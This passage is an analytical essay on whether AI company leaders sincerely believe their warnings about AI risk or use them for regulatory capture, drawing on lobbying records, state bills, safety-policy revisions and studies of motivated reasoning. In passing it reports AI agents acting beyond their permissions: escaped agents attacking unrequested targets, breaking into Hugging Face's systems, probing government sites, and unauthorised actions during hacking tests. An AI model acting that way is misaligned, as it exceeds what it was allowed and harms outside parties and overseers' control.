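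In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then also the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark of Anthropic described his fear of AI. Sacks also blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

By September 2026 Sacks was dismissing calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. His charge differs from the one in Andreessen's essay, which was about who would profit from a rule and allowed that some believers were sincere. Calling the warnings a hoax implies that the people behind them don't believe them, and Trump named a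 foreign country as the beneficiary.

Podcasts and other commentators brought the claim of regulatory capture to a wide audience that month. The Daily Wire said that companies like Anthropic want to control regulators so they can eliminate competitors "using the force of law". It suggested that Coxon's resignation was part of the plan, partly because staff at several nonprofits funded by an Anthropic investor had quickly shared his post. The funding shows a connection, but an investor who sincerely feared AI would fund the same groups. The article also said that people should take the dangers seriously even if those raising them have bad motives.

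The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that, under Amodei's proposals, only wealthy companies could afford independent testing, and restrictions on open models would hurt smaller firms. According to Willison, Anthropic has said it never advocated a ban on open-weight models. But a mandatory test could have much the same effect if the makers of open models couldn't pass it or pay for it.

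Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, objects to the word "capture". He argues that big business doesn't need to capture AI rules because the rules come from big business in the first place. The airlines' regulator had to exist before anyone could win it over, whereas AI companies can help write the first rules, so it is important to know what they have asked for.

### What the companies asked for

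If companies warn about AI to shut out competitors, we would expect them to lobby for strict laws and against exemptions for small firms. But regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own interests, can also produce weak rules or none. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, also treats capture broadly, as industry interference and government complicity.

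OpenAI lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2022 it told European officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought much stricter duties, according to documents *Time* magazine published in June 2023. In May 2023, the month he testified to the Senate, Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, but he took this back within days. Google and Microsoft also argued against treating general-purpose models as high-risk. Later in 2023 two much smaller companies, Mistral of France and Aleph Alpha of Germany, campaigned against binding rules for such models. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act, and Meta refused.

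California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI opposed it, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm also objected. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened the bill, got many of them, and then wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because the threshold that protected small companies also left out smaller models, which he said might prove just as dangerous.

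In 2025 Anthropic endorsed a lighter California bill, SB 53, which became law. It covers only models trained with enormous computing power and puts its heaviest duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although smaller developers of such models must report serious incidents. OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they met federal or European standards. Andreessen's firm opposed the bill.

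SB 53 placed a smaller burden on Anthropic than on some of its competitors, because Anthropic already published the kind of safety framework the law requires. A large rival without one would have to write it. This may be a case of raising rivals' costs, but those rivals would also be very large companies, and writing a safety framework would cost them a tiny fraction of their revenue.

Anthropic was less enthusiastic about New York's RAISE Act. In June 2025 Clark called it too broad and worried that its fines could hurt smaller companies. When the governor signed an amended version in December, both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support while asking for a federal law. Before then, a political action committee called Leading the Future had chosen the Act's sponsor, the state legislator Alex Bores, as its first target. (Such committees, known as super PACs, can spend unlimited sums to influence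 elections.)

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. It opposes what it considers excessive regulation and wants a single national standard. Meta put tens of millions of dollars into separate committees that back candidates friendly to AI. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

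Much of this money concerns federal pre-emption, where a national law stops states from making their own. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked the White House for some form of it in 2025. Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban state AI laws for ten years without setting national rules in their place, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Amodei's November 2026 essay, in which he wrote that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

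Small companies may have the most to gain from pre-emption, because fifty different state laws would bring fifty sets of fixed costs. But pre-emption also helps large companies if the national law is weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a framework OpenAI published in 2026 specified pre-emption in much more detail than the methods, thresholds and institutions for testing models. A government that adopted the framework as written could override state laws well before it could judge whether a model was safe.

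Anthropic published its own framework eight days later, proposing a testing system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft as safe. In an accompanying essay, Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop the release of dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). This fits the capture theory better than SB 53 does, because a government that can block models can keep competitors off the market. However, the same power threatens whichever company has the most capable model. In the same month, June 2026, the US government pulled Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026).

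OpenAI's record is poor evidence that it wanted heavy regulation in order to shut out startups. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". In between, the company opposed California's SB 1047 and tried to soften the EU's AI Act. Altman may have been insincere in 2023 or changed his mind later, or OpenAI's lobbyists may have had other priorities.

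Anthropic asked for more regulation more consistently, and it mostly supported laws with exemptions. Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture in a 2026 exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, writing that his company tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones. He cited the $500 million threshold in SB 53 and Anthropic's objection to a lower threshold in SB 1047, an objection that a company trying to crush startups would have had no reason to make.

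### The plan to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked for something more ambitious than any of these laws. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up, but it doesn't propose halting training. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and that OpenAI's escaped agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

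His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anybody can verify compliance.

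By that night, Parekh reports, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. Parekh also lists Satya Nadella of Microsoft as a supporter. Two days earlier, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed slowing down. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's promise that OpenAI would give independent evaluators the same kind of access. In November Amodei turned the plan into principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing.

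Who gains from a rule that slows AI development depends on which companies it slows. If a leading company is 12 months ahead of a challenger, a rule that halves only the leader's speed lets the challenger catch up in 24 months. If the rule halves both companies' speed, the leader stays ahead, and the challenger needs 24 months instead of 12 to reach the point where the leader is today.

In his exchange with Baker, Amodei said that Anthropic prefers a version that slows the very best models and lets other companies catch up. He said this would hurt the frontier companies' business and help challengers, including the makers of open-weight models. But in the September essay, he had written that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The two statements are compatible only if he meant advantage over other leading companies,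 because companies that slow down together keep their positions relative to one another even if the challengers gain on them.

Critics found several ways the leaders might benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, argues that AI companies lose more money with each generation of models, so a moratorium could rescue them from a contest they can't afford. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, believes that a real concern for safety motivates the proposal. But he also thinks that the rapid improvement of models has created several business problems for the frontier companies, and that slower progress would ease them.

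Nvidia would probably lose if a slowdown reduced demand for its chips, so Huang's opposition is no more disinterested than Amodei's support. Amodei's plan also calls for the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while it seeks cooperation on safety. Of his proposals, this one would most clearly hold back particular competitors, in this case Chinese developers. His stated reason is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and many people who own no shares in Anthropic also fear that they will.

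The second step could break antitrust law, because competitors who agree to limit what they make may be forming a cartel. Amodei conceded that some forms of coordination would need government support. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) tells the companies to stop "pretending antitrust law has to be suspended", but an article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages AI companies from working together on safety and that lawmakers should give them clearer protection. A government could reduce the risk of a cartel by approving only an agreement about safety tests and the pace of development, and by letting outsiders join on the same terms. An agreement that also covered prices or customers would be very hard to defend as a safety measure.

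Some of the people who want the tools for a slowdown work at possible challengers to the leading AI companies. Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and started Safe Superintelligence, a smaller rival, signed the employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Shengjia Zhao, who also signed, warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Their signatures are hard to explain if everyone in the industry sees the plan as a way to keep the current leaders ahead.

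So far, the only limit Anthropic has set on its own pace is the 14-day wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait hopelessly inadequate against the dangers Amodei describes. It would be just as inadequate for keeping competitors out.

### What would prove the charge

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture often claim that a rule would favour large firms, that large firms support it for this reason, and that the danger is therefore invented. Proving one of these claims does not prove the others.

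Whether a rule favours large firms depends on its text and its effects. Judging this requires knowing what compliance costs, who is exempt, whether open-weight models can pass the tests, and whether fewer companies enter the market afterwards. The sincerity of the rule's proposers doesn't settle the question, because an honest legislator can write a law that accidentally ruins small companies. R Street Institute also warns that efforts to regulate AI carry a big risk of capture. The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are strong evidence against the claim that these laws favour large firms. A general licensing system without exemptions would deserve much more suspicion, and the effect of pacing will depend on details that nobody has settled.

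Showing that firms support a rule because it hurts competitors would require evidence of their reasons, ideally internal documents. Alexander cites one account from inside OpenAI, published in the *New Yorker*. In 2017 Page Hedley, a policy adviser Amodei had hired at OpenAI, suggested that the company might prevent an arms race by forming a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley recalls that Brockman didn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept asking how to raise more money and win. In this account, an executive who wanted to win saw no advantage in coordination. But it relies on one man's memory of the meetings, and AI was a much smaller business in 2017.

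Without documents showing a company's motive, critics tend to infer it from the company's position in the market. Karpf cited Anthropic's lead as a reason to be wary of its call for a slowdown. That same month, the Daily Wire suspected Anthropic because it seemed to be falling behind OpenAI. If leading and trailing both count as signs of a motive for regulatory capture, a company's position can't help us judge whether it has one. Lobbying is better evidence, because a company that wanted to exclude small rivals would oppose the exemptions that protect them.

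Cowen (2026) argues in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the world would be better off if their own company won. On this view, they worry about safety but worry more about losing to one another, and they mainly want to win in the market rather than control a regulator. Cowen suggests watching what they spend on computing power, which was still rising in September 2026. This spending is useful but not conclusive evidence of whether they are leaving the race, because they also need chips to serve existing customers.

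Showing that the danger is invented requires evidence about AI itself, such as tests of what models can do and investigations of what has gone wrong. A company's motive for exaggerating is a reason to check its statements against people who don't share that motive. Alexander's best arguments do this. He points out that many AI researchers outside the large companies are just as concerned, and that Amodei was discussing the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. These facts make it very unlikely that the danger was deliberately invented, but they can't show that Anthropic's proposals are fair to its competitors.

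Regulation can help large companies shut out competitors and still address a real danger, as it does with drugs. Large pharmaceutical companies can afford clinical trials that would bankrupt a small one, and some of them may be glad of it, but untested drugs can still kill people.

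## What does the record show about what the speakers believe?

What speakers said before they had anything to sell, and what they have done since then when acting on the warning meant giving something up, are better evidence of what they believe than what they gain. We can't tell from their gains whether they believe the warning.

An act is evidence of belief only if someone who was just posing would have been less likely to do it. Any executive can tell an interviewer that AI might end humanity, so doing that is weak evidence compared with turning down a large contract.

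In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander gave three arguments against the theory that the warnings are a corporate plot: experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried as those inside, company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and the plots critics imagine would be "incredibly dumb". The third argument is the weakest, because companies sometimes do foolish things. The first two depend on facts that anyone can check.

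### Before there was a company to promote

Alexander's main evidence about Amodei is a conversation from 27 October 2013, when Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He had come to argue about strategy with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studied how to make superintelligent machines safe.

In MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Amodei was often on the less worried side. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described an AI that tries to increase the number of smiling faces and ends up filling the universe with them, without making anyone happy. Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student, thought this kind of failure was implausible. They also expected it wouldn't be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that only answered questions.

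In Open Philanthropy's transcript *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei doubts that an AI must be dangerous just because nobody can follow how its vision system works. But he readily agrees that a mistake in a machine that rewrites itself could corrupt its purpose. He also advises MIRI to explain in plain English why people should care about the problem, because researchers would then work on it.

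Alexander exaggerates when he says that the company heads were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. In 2013 Amodei took the danger seriously enough to debate it at length, but he wasn't predicting a catastrophe. By July 2017, when he worked at OpenAI, he was more committed. Alexander quotes a podcast from that month in which Amodei said he mainly worked on safety, on a team that so far consisted of him and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race and hoped to get rival laboratories to cooperate. According to Alexander, he also kept insisting inside OpenAI that its work was too dangerous to release, which could hardly have been advertising because customers weren't there to hear it.

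Altman was more alarmed at the start. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In a May email to Musk, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he wrote that people almost certainly couldn't stop AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google built it first. Altman's fear therefore came before OpenAI, but not long before, and it soon became his reason for starting the company.

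Musk said in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He had already invested in DeepMind but didn't co-found OpenAI until 2015.

Demis Hassabis is harder to judge this way because he co-founded DeepMind in 2010, before most people had heard his views on AI. The best early evidence comes from his co-founder Shane Legg, who in his 2008 doctoral thesis urged people to prepare for superintelligent machines. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small startup with nothing to sell, Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century".

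These statements rule out the theory that company heads invented the danger to promote their companies, but they don't show why the same people repeat the warning in 2026. Someone who was sincerely afraid at 29 may keep using the same phrases at 41 because they have become useful. This is a serious objection in Altman's case, since OpenAI began as a nonprofit and the danger helped it attract donors and scientists. A good check is what he said once OpenAI had customers.

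### Warnings that faded and came back

In late 2024, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote an essay on whether the story of AI doom was a conspiracy by the big technology companies. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped the industry, its most powerful people would be spreading it. He collected their statements and found that they mostly played down the risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called it overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a reporter that he had never worried about the technology. At the time, Elon Musk was the only head of a very large technology company who said outright that AI might destroy humanity.

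Lovely offers good evidence against an industry-wide conspiracy, but it is a much weaker defence of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose interests differ from those of the companies he surveyed. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and does best when nobody slows down, whereas Anthropic can win customers by seeming more careful than its rivals. The pattern he found has also changed, as Nadella supported a slower pace in September 2026.

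Lovely also noticed that the people who had warned loudest were softening their message. In 2023 Altman said he didn't think "we're all going to go extinct", and an essay he published in September 2024 mentioned no danger except changes to the job market. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how good a future with AI could be, partly to change his reputation as a "doomer". Lovely thought that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation had pushed both men to sound more optimistic, though he acknowledged that they might have changed their minds.

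This counts against the advertising theory, because OpenAI and Anthropic were both raising billions of dollars in 2024 and would have had good reason to predict doom then if such predictions attracted investors. It also counts against the view that the speakers put the danger first, because a person who tones down a warning to please investors has decided that something else matters more.

Both men publicly expressed alarm again in 2026, after AI agents had attacked outside companies and while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The attacks would worry anyone who believed the warnings, but the timing also fits a financial motive, so the men's quiet in 2024 is more informative.

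People have less reason to pose in private, so private conversations are a further check. An employee at one of the companies told Lovely that he or she had discussed the subject "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and that the concern was usually genuine. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (August 2026) quoted Dan Shipper, the head of the company Every, as saying there was "a lot of real concern" among researchers inside the labs. Lovely's informant is anonymous and Shipper doesn't work at a lab, so neither account is strong evidence alone, but both agree with what other reporters have heard.

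### People with less to gain

Alexander's argument about outside experts relies on Hinton and Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yann LeCun. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 50%. Bengio began campaigning in 2023 and told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Both men had spent decades on the methods behind today's AI, and people are usually reluctant to say that their greatest achievement may have been a mistake.

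Alexander writes that neither of them was affiliated with a major AI company. This became true of Hinton only when he resigned from Google, where he had worked for ten years. But he was 75 when he left and had nothing obvious to sell. He also said that Google had acted responsibly, so he doesn't seem to have been acting on a grudge.

LeCun, the third prizewinner, isn't worried. Alexander points out that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. LeCun was just as dismissive before he started it. But a listener who ignores Altman's warnings because Altman makes money from AI should be equally suspicious of LeCun's reassurance.

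Employees who give up money to speak offer stronger evidence of their beliefs than professors do, because we can measure what they gave up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Under OpenAI's rules at the time, his refusal could have cost him shares that Alexander values at $2 million. Newspapers in 2024 reported a figure nearer $1.7 million, which was most of what he owned. OpenAI dropped the rule in May 2024 after journalists exposed it, and said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo didn't know this would happen when he refused, so his choice is as strong evidence of his beliefs as if he had lost the shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

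A sceptic can accept all this and correctly reply that the honesty of Hinton, Kokotajlo and Bengio doesn't prove that Altman is honest. But outside experts still matter in two ways.

If many people who understand AI and have no shares in it are afraid of it, it would be ordinary for a chief executive who understands it to be afraid too. We don't need a hidden motive to explain his belief, though we might still need one to explain why he talks about it so much.

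People who resign in protest have also worked near the executives and have reason to embarrass them. If they had learned that the executives' fear was fake, saying so would make a much better story than calling the company careless. Yet Kokotajlo and Coxon accused their employers of recklessness, and Coxon said executives were more frightened in private than in public.

### What happened to the promises

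Companies have also promised to act on their warnings. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models. If a model crossed a certain threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to add stronger safeguards. It would pause development and deployment if it couldn't add them in time.

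On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in the company making promises on its own "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave a fuller explanation. Its tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. The US government had also become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And no company could provide some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as protecting a model from the best state hackers.

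The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version already had an escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its rules in an "extreme emergency". A later version widened the clause to cover cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic failed to correct people who took the promise as binding.

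Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections. It added regular Risk Reports, in which it must assess the overall danger of its models and explain why it is going ahead. But security strong enough to stop state hackers from stealing a model is now only a recommendation Anthropic makes to the whole industry. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Many of them now expect it to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

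Anthropic admitted that it might not pause, and got bad headlines for it. A company that was only posing could more easily have kept the promise, taken the credit and relied on the footnote when the time came to pause. Williams and Freund consider this option and think it would have tempted Anthropic to understate the danger of its models. But Anthropic may have acted out of self-interest. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a promise that Anthropic didn't expect to keep could have become a legal problem.

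The change is therefore little evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger, and more evidence of how much they will give up for that belief. They are no longer willing to promise to let a less careful rival get ahead of them.

OpenAI's record on promises is worse. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control superintelligence, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI broke up the team and spread its work across other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its equivalent of Anthropic's policy, so that it could relax some safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without them.

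Announcing a safety team brings a company good publicity, but running one takes computing power that could otherwise go to products. OpenAI announced its team and later disbanded it. A company that wanted the publicity more than the research might do that, but so might a divided company, and Sutskever and Leike were certainly serious.

### Acts that cost money

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because it wanted more time for safety testing and didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then started the race and became the most famous AI company in the world. Anthropic didn't draw attention to its decision at the time, so publicity can't have been the motive. But nobody knew yet how popular a chatbot would be, so Anthropic may not have realised how much it was giving up.

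Anthropic knew what a leading model was worth by the time it restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026. But the restriction also brought it enormous publicity, so this more expensive decision is not clearly better evidence of what the company believes.

In the same week of February 2026 that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms for military use of Claude. He would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and officials had threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could frighten off other customers. After he refused, they did so. Some people switched from ChatGPT to Claude in sympathy, but Amodei could hardly have counted on that.

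A company that only cared about money would probably have signed. The refusal is the best evidence that Amodei will give up money for a principle, but the principle concerned what governments might do with AI. We can't infer from the refusal whether he expects AI to escape human control.

OpenAI's pauses in training bear more directly on that question. On 7 August 2026 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model improves by trying tasks and getting rewards for success. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, along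 with many other experiments.

OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

The pause came at a bad time for OpenAI. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the company had revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic. OpenAI also had an operating loss of $12.3 billion that quarter, and some shareholders were disappointed. The new safeguards included monitoring its models for suspicious behaviour, which by OpenAI's estimate took about 20% as much computing power as running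 them.

Liu also reports that some people online called the pause fashionable marketing. Others wondered whether companies would start to blame safety whenever a training run went badly, since outsiders can't tell a safety pause from a failed run. Altman said OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones.

There are other reasons to be cautious about inferring belief from the pause. OpenAI's own framework had committed it to stop once a model reached the critical level, and breaking that rule would have been embarrassing and perhaps illegal in California. OpenAI's agents had also just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Any business whose software breaks into other companies' systems has to fix it, whether or not its chief executive worries about extinction.

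OpenAI paused training again in September after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company said in late October that it had resumed training with tighter security and had cut off the models' internet access. Two pauses in three months are hard to dismiss as a stunt, and they suggest that OpenAI is sincerely worried about losing control of its agents during training. They are much weaker evidence of what it believes about superintelligence.

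Anthropic didn't join the first pause. It said its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That claim served Anthropic's interests against a struggling competitor. But Britain's AI Security Institute had recently recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during tests of their hacking skills, and most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

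### Why would a believer keep building?

All of these companies are still racing to build AI, which many listeners consider the best evidence that their leaders don't mean what they say. The clearest example is Musk, who registered his own AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the pause letter.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) explains why someone who truly feared AI might keep building it. SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") is the view that people who fear AI should quit and tell the world why. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, but if governments don't agree to one, he wants the most safety-minded companies to be ahead. They could then stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to do alignment research with help from very capable AI systems. They would release the result just before a careless rival caught up.

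Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, finds this too convenient. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026), he compares the plan with openly domineering talk about winning the AI race. He writes that the tone is completely different, but in both cases people who think they are the good guys build a dangerous thing as fast as possible before the bad guys do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason not to. He also argues that pushing the technology forward uses up the remaining time.

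Buterin and Mowshowitz are mainly arguing about what a believer ought to do, which is a separate question from whether racing is evidence of disbelief. Suppose an executive thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a careless rival leads and 20% if he does. He will keep building, and so will an executive who thinks the chance is zero. Their companies look the same from outside, so racing alone doesn't show whether an executive believes in the risk.

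The believer's decision depends entirely on the five percentage points by which he believes his work lowers the risk. If his work instead speeds up the race and raises everyone's risk to 30%, he should stop. Nobody can measure these numbers, and he has a strong financial incentive to choose estimates that let him continue.

### Believing what pays

This leads to what I'd expect most psychologists to raise first.

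 People can come to believe whatever it suits them to believe, and they do it without lying.

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues showed how this works in a 1995 experiment. They gave students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident, told each student to act for one side, and asked them to predict what a judge had awarded. Although everyone read the same documents and could earn money for accurate guesses, those acting for the injured man predicted about $18,500 more than their opponents. When students read the file before learning their side, the gap shrank to about $7,000.

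The second result supports Alexander's use of early statements. Altman, Musk and Legg formed their view of the danger before they had much to gain from it, so self-interest is unlikely to have produced that view. Amodei's case is less clear because his worry grew during the same years as his career in AI. But he was also learning more about AI in those years, and Hinton, who had no company to promote, became more worried too.

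The speakers' belief that the world is safer if they build the technology deserves more suspicion. Altman reached it within three months of calling AI the greatest threat to humanity. Amodei reached it when he left OpenAI to help start Anthropic, and Musk when he started xAI. Each picked the answer that put him in charge, and at most one of them can be right that the world is safest with his own company in the lead.

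Babcock and Loewenstein later looked for ways to reduce the bias. Telling students about it didn't help, because they assumed only their opponents had it. Asking them to list the weaknesses in their own case removed most of the gap. Anthropic has to do something similar in its Risk Reports, although, as Williams and Freund note, the company still largely assesses itself.

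## How do listeners decide whether a warning is honest?

Few people who hear an AI executive's warning know what he said in 2013 or how many shares his former employees gave up. They usually have one sentence from a news story and a rough idea of his job. Psychologists have studied how people judge a speaker's motives from information like this, and economists have worked out how much a listener can learn from a speaker who has something to gain.

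### Looking for another reason

In the early 1970s the psychologist Harold Kelley described two rules that people seem to follow when they explain behaviour. Under the discounting principle, people give one cause less credit for an act when they can see another possible cause. If a warning about AI might also attract investors, listeners become less sure that fear prompted it. Under the augmentation principle, people give a cause more credit when someone acted despite a good reason not to. An employee who risks his job to warn about AI therefore seems unusually sincere.

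It is reasonable to discount a warning from someone who wants publicity, but only up to a point. Imagine 100 executives, of whom half believe that AI is dangerous and half want publicity. If the two traits are unrelated, 25 executives have both, 25 only believe in the danger, 25 only want publicity and 25 have neither. Suppose everyone with at least one of these traits gives a warning. Of the 75 who do, 50 believe it, which is 67%. If a listener then learns that one of these speakers wants publicity, the chance that the speaker believes the warning falls to 50%, because 25 of the 50 executives who want publicity believe AI is dangerous. The chance was also 50% before the speaker gave the warning, so the listener should ignore it as evidence of the speaker's beliefs, but has no reason to think the speaker is lying.

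Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) proposed that people look for causes only until they have enough to explain what happened, then ignore or dismiss any others. Someone who reasons this way hears that Anthropic is about to sell shares, takes that as the explanation for its warnings and considers no other. In Shaklee and Fischhoff's last experiment, this habit weakened when participants had more reason to think carefully and had to face the fact that they were ignoring other causes.

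Sometimes people don't discount at all. In *When discounting fails*, Rosenfield and Stephan (1977) had students read about the personality of a man called Bob and his group's attitude to open hostility, then showed them a video of him insulting someone in a group discussion. By Kelley's principle, students who had read that the whole group approved of hostility should have blamed Bob's character less than those who had read that only a majority did, but they didn't. After a second experiment, Rosenfield and Stephan suggested that people may discount only those causes they had no information about beforehand.

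If that is right, news of a share sale will affect listeners much more when they know little about the speaker. Someone who first heard of Amodei last week has little else to judge him by, while someone who has followed him for ten years already has a view of what he believes and may not change it.

### Honest but biased

In 1966, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. Students read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal argued that courts and prosecutors should have more power, or that they should have less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for less power, which would have suited him. But when he argued for more, he was very persuasive, about as much so as the prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* cites the experiment to show that people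 trust a speaker who can put self-interest aside.

Later research found no significant difference in persuasiveness between such reluctant witnesses and neutral ones, though both were more persuasive than biased witnesses. So a speaker who argues against his own interest may only avoid the penalty for bias, without gaining an advantage over someone who had no interest to begin with. An AI executive who seems reluctant would then be about as convincing as an ordinary professor.

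Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken (1978) looked more closely at what listeners suspect. According to Wood's *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), the researchers gave people a story about a small town in the American West whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The participants had no preference at first. They then read a speech in which a lawyer running for mayor argued for protecting the river.

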